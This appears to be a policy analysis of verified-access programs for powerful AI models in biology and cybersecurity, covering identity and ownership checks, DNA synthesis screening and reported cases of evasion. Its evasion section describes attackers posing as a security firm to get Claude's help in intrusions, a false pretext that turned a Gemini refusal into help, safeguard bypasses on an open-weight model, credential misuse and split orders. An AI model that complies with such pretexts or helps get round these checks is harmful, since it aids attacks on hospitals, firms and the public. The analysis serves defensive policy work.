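The company is this cautious because it found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user "significant uplift". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, 5.1, put that model above the lower of two thresholds, at which it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

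In late August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. Applicants had to verify that they were principal investigators (heads of research groups) or the equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution. Passing this check did not at first remove the blocks on professional biology work in the company's Fable models.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

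The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, does remove some of the blocks. It had enrolled its first participants by late August. In early September, Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of US organizations" and was talking to the government about adding partners in the US and abroad.

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Members of the program get safeguards suited to professional research and development in the life sciences, and all other safeguards stay in place. For example, the cyber filters would still apply to a virologist in the program who asked for a software exploit.

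In November, Anthropic invited biomedical research organizations to apply for its newest version through a "recently expanded" program (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The program also covers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says life sciences researchers can now apply for advanced capabilities, but it does not mention whether the September limit to American organizations has ended. The virologist could fill in the form without knowing whether the institute's location makes it ineligible.

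The looser safeguards may matter more to a biologist than access to Mythos. When Anthropic tested several models on designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. A member who got only Opus might therefore lose little on this kind of work, though the gap could be larger on other biological tasks.

Mythos 5.2 costs the same per word as the public Fable 5.2, so price is not an added obstacle to using the program. The 30-day retention rule could be an obstacle, because a drug company may not want its unpublished molecules stored on another company's servers. Anthropic lets eligible members of its cyber program keep zero data retention for Mythos 5.2 but does not mention the same exception for life scientists.

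The table shows the position at the start of December 2026.

| Program | Who can apply | Applicants outside the US | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations whose research purpose fits their mission | No country rule in the terms | General-purpose models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organizations, with a sponsored plan for academic labs | Accepted worldwide | The specialized life sciences model |
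| OpenAI Rosalind Biodefense Program | Teams building defensive tools | Accepted worldwide | Free API use of GPT-Rosalind |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals and organizations | US organizations only in September; current page lists no countries | Mythos 5.2, plus Opus and Sonnet models, with looser biology safeguards |

### Why a biologist is harder to check than a penetration tester

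A penetration tester can show written permission from the system's owner, which the provider could confirm by phone. Influenza has no owner who could give a biologist similar permission. The biologist can show a laboratory permit or a letter from an ethics committee, but these prove only that the institution may do a type of work, not what a particular scientist intends to do with an answer.

Legitimate and harmful biology work often look the same. Anthropic's August announcement points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. It also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to purify the venom would look alarming without a stated medical purpose, but a poisoner could claim that purpose too.

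Membership of a real institution may not be enough to justify access either. According to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic traced some requests to a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Researchers had disguised the purpose of their work to get past the safeguards.

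Checks on a user's name, employer and stated purpose are better at stopping impostors than at stopping an institution whose own government wants a weapon. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs. An applicant from a laboratory in one of those states could give a real name and employer, and the stated purpose might match the laboratory's official mission.

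Restricting access also gives defenders less of the time they need in biology than in software. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw and send customers the fix within days. CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready about three months after scientists identify a new threat, a goal the world has not yet met.

On the other hand, instructions for making a virus are useless without materials, equipment and people who can do the laboratory work, and getting each of these gives somebody else a chance to notice. Working exploit code, by contrast, can do damage as soon as someone runs it.

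### The DNA supplier as a second gate

One such chance comes when a laboratory orders synthetic DNA. Most researchers don't make long stretches of DNA themselves. They send the sequence of letters to a company, which manufactures the molecule and ships it.

A careful supplier uses software to compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is, whether the institution exists and does this kind of research, and why it needs the material. The supplier can then ask for more evidence or refuse the order. This check has an advantage over the AI provider's because the supplier sees the physical thing the customer wants, not just a question about it.

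Comparison with known sequences can miss a protein that works like a toxin but has little resemblance to any toxin in the database. AI makes this weakness more serious because a model might design such a protein. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants in Rosalind Biodefense, is working on screening by function, which tries to predict what a piece of DNA would do. The company plans to test GPT-Rosalind, which helps customers design molecules, for this purpose. If it works, suppliers could use the model to catch dangerous molecules.

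Governments have been slow to make this screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which scientists with federal research money were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. Because it relied on research funding, the framework created no general duty to screen orders from private buyers. An executive order of May 2025 called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

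Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 asking suppliers to check sequences and customers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require suppliers in the EU market to screen. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to it before it becomes law. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents and bars individuals from buying them. It sets no specific procedure for screening DNA orders.

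Suppose the virologist gets access to GPT-Rosalind, uses it to design part of a vaccine, and orders the DNA from a supplier in country D. An American company has checked the virologist, but the law of country D determines what the supplier has to check. If the institute has no US federal grant, the American framework would not cover the purchase. If country D has no screening rule, the supplier decides for itself what to check.

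A dishonest customer could look for the least careful supplier, or split an order for a dangerous sequence among several companies so that none of them sees the whole, much like a decomposition attack on a model. One strict country cannot prevent this if companies in neighbouring countries sell to anyone.

A careful supplier in country D may instead refuse an honest virologist's order because it has never heard of her small institute in country B, even though OpenAI has already examined the institute's documents. OpenAI's biology terms contain no procedure for passing an approval on to a DNA supplier, and the supplier has no routine way to warn OpenAI that an approved customer has placed a suspicious order.

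The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that synthesis companies share data to identify fraudulent or malicious customers. Including AI providers could catch someone who gets design help from one company and orders the material from another. It would also spread information about legitimate scientists' unpublished work, and an unfounded suspicion at one company could shut a researcher out of all of them.

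Even with universal screening, an attacker might steal a natural sample or use a benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA. Controls on pathogens and laboratory equipment address part of this risk.

### Design tools without a front door

Specialized biological design tools learn from data such as protein structures or genomes, and they propose new molecules or predict how existing ones behave. They are harder to restrict than Mythos or GPT-Rosalind because many are open, and users anywhere can download them without notifying anyone.

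In work Anthropic announced in September, its staff gave Mythos 5.1, a general model, open-source tools for designing and folding proteins, then sent the resulting designs to two outside organizations for laboratory tests. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs bound, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical for the field. One target was a Nipah virus protein, and a design that binds strongly to it might be the start of a treatment.

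The tools were available to everyone, and Mythos added skill in using them. Blocking Mythos therefore deprives beginners of that skill, but experienced protein designers can carry on without it. How much the block improves safety depends on which group is the greater threat.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5.1 rewrite parts of seven open models so that they ran 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. One of them was Evo 2, which works on whole genomes. The company said it planned to publish the improvements, noting that academic laboratories often can't afford engineers for this work. Poorer institutions would benefit the most, but the improvements would also lower costs for anyone else who wanted to use an unrestricted tool.

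Supporters of managed access, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, propose matching restrictions to each tool's danger. Most tools could stay open. Developers would keep the riskiest on their own servers or release them only to people whose identity, affiliation and purpose they had checked. But many developers are university groups, which are unlikely to have staff who can vet applicants from around the world. A shared verification service could do the vetting for them, if its checks were good enough for every developer that relied on them.

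Developers can also limit the tool itself. Evo 2, released in 2025, was trained on data that excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. This approach requires no identity check and treats users in every country alike. It also makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses for good reasons, and someone with suitable data and expertise may be able to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further.

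Managed access could make design tools harder to obtain for scientists outside well-known institutions. A public health laboratory in a poor country can download most of these tools today. Under managed access, it might need an official email address, a biosafety committee and a named person responsible for security before it could use the riskiest ones. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers without biosafety certificates, which would help provided somebody paid for reviewers who knew the country well enough to judge the application.

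## What a provider can check about a person in another country

To judge an application from abroad, a provider may need to establish six facts: whether the applicant is a real person, where they are, their nationality, who employs them, who owns that employer, and whether the owner of the target system has permitted the work. The tester in country B could prove some of these but not others, for example by sending a genuine passport while working for a shell company. Many of those who hold the evidence are abroad and have no duty to answer the provider.

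| Fact | Main evidence | Who issues it | Main weakness abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is real | Photo ID and a live selfie | Governments | The provider may not accept or recognize the document |
| Location | Network address, payment card | Network operators, banks | VPNs, roaming phones, old bank accounts |
| Nationality | Passport, many national ID cards | Governments | Other accepted IDs may omit it, and dual citizens can choose |
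| Employer | Work email, business register | The employer, company registries | Registers list companies but seldom their staff |
| Owner of the employer | Ownership records | Registries, using what companies report | Many records are closed, missing or false |
| Permission for the target | Contract or signed letter | The target's owner | The provider may not know who had authority to sign |

### A genuine document and a matching face

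Anthropic uses Persona, the same verification company OpenAI uses, to check photo IDs and selfies. A match between the two makes it likely that the applicant is the person on the ID.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company accepts documents from "most countries" but does not list them. Persona's own coverage does not show which documents Anthropic accepts, because Persona's client decides what to require, as Persona's *Which documents can I use?* explains. Amazon KDP, a self-publishing service, is stricter but clearer. It publishes a table of accepted documents by country, and people from countries missing from the table cannot open an account. They can find this out before submitting any documents.

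Anthropic refuses digital IDs, photocopies, employee badges and temporary paper documents. Refusing digital IDs makes sense for a check that relies on photographs, since a picture of a phone screen is easy to fake. But this rule also excludes some valid documents, such as the digital passport that Ukrainians carry in a government app.

Few reviewers can recognize a good forgery from every country, but most modern passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has digitally signed. Software anywhere can check that signature. Anthropic asks for a photo ID and a camera, but its instructions do not mention the chip. Even a perfect chip check would not stop a hostile government, which can issue its own agents genuine passports in false names.

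### Location and nationality

Providers can infer a user's country from their network address, using commercial databases that are correct for most home and office connections. Users can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server somewhere else. Honest users can also appear to be in the wrong country. A roaming phone usually sends its data through its home operator, so a Russian visitor to Georgia may look like a user in Russia. A payment card identifies the bank's country, but many migrants still use an account from the country they left.

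These guesses matter because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their services by country. OpenAI warns that it may block customers who use its API, or offer access to it, from a country not on its list of supported countries. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make a similar list part of the customer contract. Neither list includes China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba or Venezuela.

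In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's list of countries with API access included 13 that were missing from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*: Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. An Ebola researcher in the Democratic Republic of Congo could therefore apply to OpenAI's biology program, while Anthropic would reject the same person because of their address.

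An identity document may not show a person's nationality. Anthropic accepts either a passport, which does, or a driver's license, which usually doesn't. A dual citizen can also choose which passport to send. These gaps shouldn't matter much under Anthropic's regional policy, which does not mention citizenship.

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One said he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia, all countries that Anthropic supports. A user in Georgia received a letter citing "a large number of signals" of policy violations, without naming any violation.

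EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some Chinese citizens kept their accounts after a check. Another passed on October 31 but lost the account after a second review on November 12.

People who lose accounts are more likely to post about it than people who keep theirs. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints Meduza collected. The real cause of the lost accounts may have been a VPN or a purchase from a reseller. Or Anthropic may treat a passport as evidence of where someone lives when it has no better evidence. A location rule would then work partly as a nationality rule, and emigrants would be harmed most.

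Providers may soon have to collect users' nationality. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company suspended everyone's access to them because it could not sort its users by nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

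### The employer and its owners

A work email address proves that someone controls a mailbox at that domain, but registering a convincing domain costs a few dollars. A business register adds the firm's official name, number and address. It usually does not list employees, which is one reason providers rely on the firm's administrator to say who belongs to the team.

Registers also vary in quality. Britain's Companies House lets anyone look up a company for free, but for most of its history it published filings without checking who had submitted them. It began requiring directors to verify their identity only in November 2025. An honest firm in country B benefits less from being registered if the register is on paper or in a language that nobody on the review team reads.

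Anthropic also needs to know who owns the firm. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) barred organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the organizations operate. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies' foreign subsidiaries remain subject to this pressure. It also wanted to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's answers.

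An updated Anthropic policy took effect on November 12, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the policy excludes any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or organizations there. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports that the exclusion also applies to access through cloud platforms and resellers.

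Anthropic called the update a clarification, and Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that the list of supported countries had not changed since May. Under the rules Meduza describes, a Russian company's employees cannot use Claude even if they live in a supported country.

The press accounts leave it unclear whether a firm owned by an emigrant from an unsupported region could get access. EconoTimes refers to owners in unsupported regions, while Meduza refers to owners "from" them. If a Russian engineer emigrated to Armenia and started a security firm there, EconoTimes' description would admit the firm, but Meduza's might exclude it.

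Indirect ownership is also hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of an investment fund, which owns 60% of a security firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives 36%, well under Anthropic's 2025 threshold, although the Chinese company can outvote everyone else at both levels. US sanctions rules treat any company at least half owned by a sanctioned party as sanctioned too, then apply the same test to the companies it owns. Anthropic's 2025 announcement does not specify how to calculate indirect stakes, but the present bar on control would probably exclude the Singapore firm.

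Finding a company's owner is harder still. The useful record is a register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down, on privacy grounds, the rule that opened these registers to the general public. Outsiders now generally need to show a legitimate interest, which EU law ties mainly to fighting money laundering, so an AI company might not qualify. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a federal register, which the public could not search anyway. An American provider may therefore learn more from public records about a firm in London than about one in Delaware.

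The ownership rule has been hard to enforce even against famous companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among those the rule could affect. In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that ByteDance and Ant Group had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. An unknown firm whose listed owner is a stand-in for somebody else would be much harder to find than these groups, whose subsidiaries are well known.

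When a person buys access through a reseller, the provider may see only the reseller's address and bank card. Since November 20, OpenAI has required approval for outside services that connect users directly to its models. EconoTimes reported that these services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

Governments publish sanctions lists free of charge, and the lists are easier to search than ownership records. They contain only people and organizations that a government has already identified, so a search won't find a new front company. Arabic, Chinese and Russian names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. An exact search misses some of them, and a looser search flags unrelated people with similar names. The provider needs a birth date or passport number to tell these people apart, and many entries lack both.

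Ownership is an imperfect measure of the danger Anthropic described, because a government can also pressure an employee through relatives at home, which no company register would show.

### Permission to attack the target

A provider normally checks a person's identity once, but a security tester needs new permission for every job. Permission to break into one hospital in March does not cover breaking into another in April.

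Anthropic takes the word of in-house and government red teams that their targets have agreed to be tested. A small testing firm can send a recent contract, which it may redact to protect the client's privacy. If the firm has blacked out the client's name, Anthropic cannot call the client. The contract shows that the firm has had a client, but it does not show that the firm's next target has agreed to be tested.

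Checking a letter of permission from abroad takes local knowledge. A hospital's IT manager may be able to authorize a test in one country but may need the health ministry's approval in another. The hospital may also rent its servers from a cloud company with its own rules.

Part of this check could work the same way in every country. Website owners already prove control of a domain by adding a code that a certificate company gives them. An AI provider could ask the tester's client to do the same before unlocking attacks on that domain. This would not cover a power station's control system or a hospital's internal network, where a test can do the most damage. The provider would also have to restrict the model to the approved target.

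### Credentials that are easier to get in some countries

Credentials are one way for an unfamiliar firm to show that it does real security work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, because such evidence is harder to forge and the reviewer doesn't have to judge an unknown company in an unfamiliar country.

The credentials it names favor the United States and Britain. For individual testers, they include OSCP and GPEN, both from American organizations, and the registered tester certificate from CREST, a body founded in Britain. For firms, they include CHECK, the British government's scheme for companies that test its systems, and assessor status under FedRAMP, the US federal program for cloud security. A firm in country B has little reason to seek either accreditation unless it wants work from the British or US government.

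Testers can take the OSCP exam online from many countries, so it is more open than CHECK. But the exam and its course together cost well over $1,500, which can be several months' pay in a poorer country, and a small firm without an accreditation needs two testers with such certificates. FIRST has teams in more than 100 countries, but existing members have to sponsor a new one, so joining is easier where FIRST already has members. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

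FIRST, CREST and the CVE program publish directories that show where their members are. Anthropic also accepts firms authorized to assign CVE numbers to new flaws, and the CVE directory lists far more of these organizations in the United States than in any other country. A breakdown of OSCP holders by country would have to come from OffSec, which runs the exam. The United States also has more security firms, so raw totals would not prove unfairness. A better measure would be the share of competent testers in each country who hold a credential the provider accepts.

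Some governments already keep lists that could help a provider check applicants. Singapore licenses penetration testing firms, and India's national incident response agency publishes a list of approved security auditors. The accreditations Anthropic names are examples, so a reviewer might accept these too, but the applicant can't know in advance. A provider that accepted them would be trusting the government that keeps the list, and a state that wanted access for its own hackers could add their firm to it.

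### Screening 1,000 applicants

With poor records, a provider admits more hostile applicants and refuses more honest ones. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 1,000 people apply and 20 of them are hostile. With good records, vetting stops 90% of the hostile applicants and refuses 5% of the honest ones. With poor records, it stops 60% of the hostile applicants and refuses 25% of the honest ones.

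| Result | Good records | Poor records |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile applicants stopped | 18 | 12 |
| Hostile applicants admitted | 2 | 8 |
| Honest applicants refused | 49 | 245 |
| Honest applicants admitted | 931 | 735 |
| Hostile share of those admitted | 0.2% | 1.1% |

If 20 in 1,000 applicants are hostile, a provider with good records refuses about three honest applicants for every hostile one it stops. With poor records, it refuses about 20. If only 2 in 1,000 are hostile, a provider with poor records refuses more than 200 honest applicants for every hostile one it stops.

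The hostile share of members stays low in both cases, but the damage depends more on how many hostile members get in and what they can do. Any one of the eight might be able to shut down the hospital in country C. The provider could demand more documents to keep attackers out, but honest firms in countries with poor records often could not supply them. Accepting weaker documents would admit more of those firms and more attackers. To admit fewer attackers while also rejecting fewer honest firms, the provider needs better evidence, such as a reliable local register or a reviewer who knows the country.

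To replace the invented rates, a provider would need the number of applications and refusals from each country, and the results of a slower second review of a random sample of both refused and admitted applicants. It could also hire people to apply with forged papers and front companies, then count how many got in. These tests would measure how well the vetting works, but not how many real applicants are hostile, because the provider would count an undetected spy as an honest member.

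## How verified access has been evaded

Most of the evasion that AI companies have documented got past ordinary barriers, such as the refusal to serve customers in China, checks on new accounts, or filters on public models. Outsiders reached a model that its provider had reserved for selected organizations in only one well-documented case. This is weak evidence that verification works, because providers can report only the evasion they notice and attackers have had little time to test the programs. OpenAI's cyber program dates from February 2026 and Anthropic's three tiers from October.

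### False accounts and resold access

In the largest known case, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's regional rules barred all three companies from using Claude.

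The people behind the three copying campaigns got access through resellers, which open accounts in bulk and sell the use of them to people the provider will not serve. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Across the three campaigns, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also produce, so anyone checking them one at a time would probably have missed most of them.

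Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, then used network and account data to trace them to the three companies. In some cases, other firms had seen the same users on their own services. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. In response to the campaigns, Anthropic added new detection systems, shared technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and tightened verification for the types of account that fraudsters had exploited most.

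Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in who was responsible, but it did not publish the underlying data or measure how much the copying had improved the three companies' models. Anthropic competes with these companies and cited the case in support of US export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

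A reseller abroad mainly risks losing accounts. Reselling breaks the provider's terms, but to recover damages the provider would have to identify the reseller and sue, perhaps in a country whose courts have no interest in enforcing an American company's list of supported regions.

Reselling a verified member's account would do more harm than reselling an ordinary one, because unchecked customers could then use the unlocked functions. It would also be harder to do in bulk, since Anthropic's upper tiers limit the number of seats and require members to turn off API keys in its console. A reseller therefore could not hand out copies of a key.

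### Stolen keys

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it accused of stealing customers' API keys for its Azure OpenAI service. The group allegedly used the keys to get around the service's safeguards and sold the access to others, who made harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. Microsoft had noticed the misuse that July. A US court let it seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

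Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys itself, and an American court could help it take down the group's website. Punishing people in four jurisdictions is much harder, and a civil judgment from Virginia would probably have little effect on a defendant in Iran. Microsoft did not say how many customers had keys stolen, and its account of the group comes mainly from its own complaint.

The thieves used ordinary business accounts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported how often people steal logins that have relaxed cyber or biology safeguards. The hardware keys and network allowlists that OpenAI now requires in parts of its program should make such thefts rarer, but they do little to stop a member from lending out a login.

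### A contractor's login opens Mythos

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. They had gained access on April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and had used the model regularly since.

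One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, and the group used this person's credentials to access Mythos, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) described the contractor's access as only part of the explanation for how the group got in. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the access was real. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity work, but this is harder to confirm from outside.

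Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's environment and had no sign that the activity had spread further. The statement does not make clear whether Anthropic's own monitoring had detected anything before journalists contacted the company. California's cybersecurity center (Cal-CSIC) warned organizations about the incident in *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), but it relied on a Reuters story. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, the number of people involved, or the countries they were in.

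This is the clearest known breach of restricted access, and no applicant had to deceive a reviewer. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners carefully, but people at Anthropic's suppliers could also reach the model. The tester in country B might spend weeks collecting certificates and client references for Red Team Access, while someone who knows a contractor's employee uses a stronger model on the first day. Seat limits and hardware keys for customers do not help unless the provider applies similar rules to its own contractors.

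### Attackers who pose as defenders

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Its operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences.

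Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, treats the campaign as the point at which AI went from "assisting hackers to acting as the cyber operator itself". However, people still had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes overstated what it had found or claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

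Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days working out its extent. It closed accounts as it identified them, told affected organizations, and worked with the authorities. It did not name the victims or publish technical evidence that would let outsiders check its attribution to China. Google described a smaller case the same month, in which Gemini refused a China-linked user and then helped after the user gave a false but innocent-sounding reason.

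These attackers did not evade verification, because nobody had asked them to prove their claims. Their success is therefore an argument for verified access. A program that required a registered firm, a client reference and certified testers would have rejected an unsupported claim. But a state intelligence service can register a firm, employ certified testers and arrange for a friendly client to vouch for them. The check would have delayed this group and exposed it to more scrutiny, though probably not enough to make it give up.

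More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included a suspected Russia-linked spying campaign against Ukraine and attempts to develop biological weapons (Vicens and Baptista, *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, Reuters, 2026), as well as cases tied to Iran and Yemen (Constantin, *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, 2026). Apart from one case of copying, all the misuse involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the models below Fable and Mythos in Anthropic's range.

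These cases do not establish that the controls on the strongest models worked. Mythos Preview did not exist for the first four months of that period, and Fable 5 was available for less than three months of it. The attackers may also have found weaker models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed the misuse of stronger ones. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, not typical, so they cannot be used to estimate how often any model is misused.

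### Approved members who get forbidden help

Public evidence is thinnest on verified members who obtain help that their tier does not allow. The most suggestive evidence is that in February Anthropic listed security research programs, educational accounts and startup programs among the routes that fraudsters most often exploited to set up accounts. Anthropic did not say how many of the accounts came through security research programs or whether any of them had relaxed safeguards.

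A single tester's report of getting forbidden help would be hard to interpret. The tester may have found a real weakness, or the classifier may have let one request through by chance. The tier may also have allowed the request, since its limits depend on authorization and purpose as well as subject. To tell these apart, someone would need to repeat the request many times from accounts in each tier and have an expert judge whether the answers were useful.

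Misuse in the upper tiers may not require bypassing safeguards, because a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber rarely refuses. If an approved tester used it against a hospital without permission, OpenAI would probably have to learn from the hospital or the tester's firm that nobody had agreed to the test.

Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards that Fable 5 applies to the general public, but this does not show whether anyone has evaded verified access. Verified members face fewer of those safeguards, so they have less to bypass.

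Providers could fill much of this gap without exposing anyone's work. They could publish how many members they removed for misuse, how they found out, and how long the misuse lasted. They could also enrol outside testers under realistic cover and see whether monitoring catches them when they break the rules.

### Models with no front door

An attacker who cannot get into Mythos or Daybreak can download a weaker model that has no admission check. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a late-September study by Anthropic staff, puts the open-weight model GLM-5.3 at roughly the level at which Mythos Preview caused alarm in April. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build a complete exploit without human help.

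GLM-5.3 has some safeguards, but simple techniques bypassed them in 64–100% of simulated attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic made this comparison and has a commercial reason to do so. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a similar result from the nonprofit SaferAI, whose tests found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

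Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By mid-September the US government was assessing it as an open-weight model, so the partners' head start lasted a few weeks at most.

Once the parameters are public, no state can withdraw them everywhere. The US government can order Anthropic to cut off the tester in country B, but it cannot delete GLM-5.3 from the tester's computer. China could order Z.ai to stop distributing the model, and country B could ban its use, but copies would survive in other countries. The British government's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The institute also recognizes the benefits of models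 that users can run privately and that no provider can shut down. Hugging Face relied on such a model when commercial models refused to analyze the attack on its servers.

Z.ai's own figures suggest that GLM-5.3 is a closer substitute for Anthropic's Mythos 5 in finding software flaws than in exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4% against 78.0%. In a six-hour test of the same skill, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

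A provider that blocks flaw-finding now withholds little that an attacker can't download. Blocking exploit writing still protects something, because the downloadable model is clearly worse at it. Anthropic draws roughly this line between its Defense Access and Red Team Access. It will have to move the line as open-weight models improve, or the program will burden honest testers without slowing anyone else.

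### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about two to seven months. Researchers make each estimate by finding an older closed model with about the same score as a recent open-weight one, then counting the time between two dates. They test different skills and choose different dates, which explains much of the disagreement.

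The research group Epoch AI has a cybersecurity version of its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry identified GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on this index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the six-to-seven-month estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March, seven months earlier (157), and GPT-5.5 from April, six months earlier (162). By then two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

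*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Kimi's release on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out.

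The two methods measure the lag up to different dates. Epoch AI counted back from October, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Counted from its release, GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind the first closed models to beat its score. The equivalent figure for Kimi is two months. The cyber lag is therefore about twice the general lag whichever date is used.

Some of the remaining difference may come from timing, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch AI made its comparison. Epoch AI also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use, while Raschka counted only models that the public could use. Open-weight developers may also be further behind on cyber, and Epoch AI's general estimate supports this. In May 2026 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its general index, up from the three months listed for October 2025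 in its *Open-weight models*.

| Skill tested | Date of estimate | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | Average of leading models | About 3 months |
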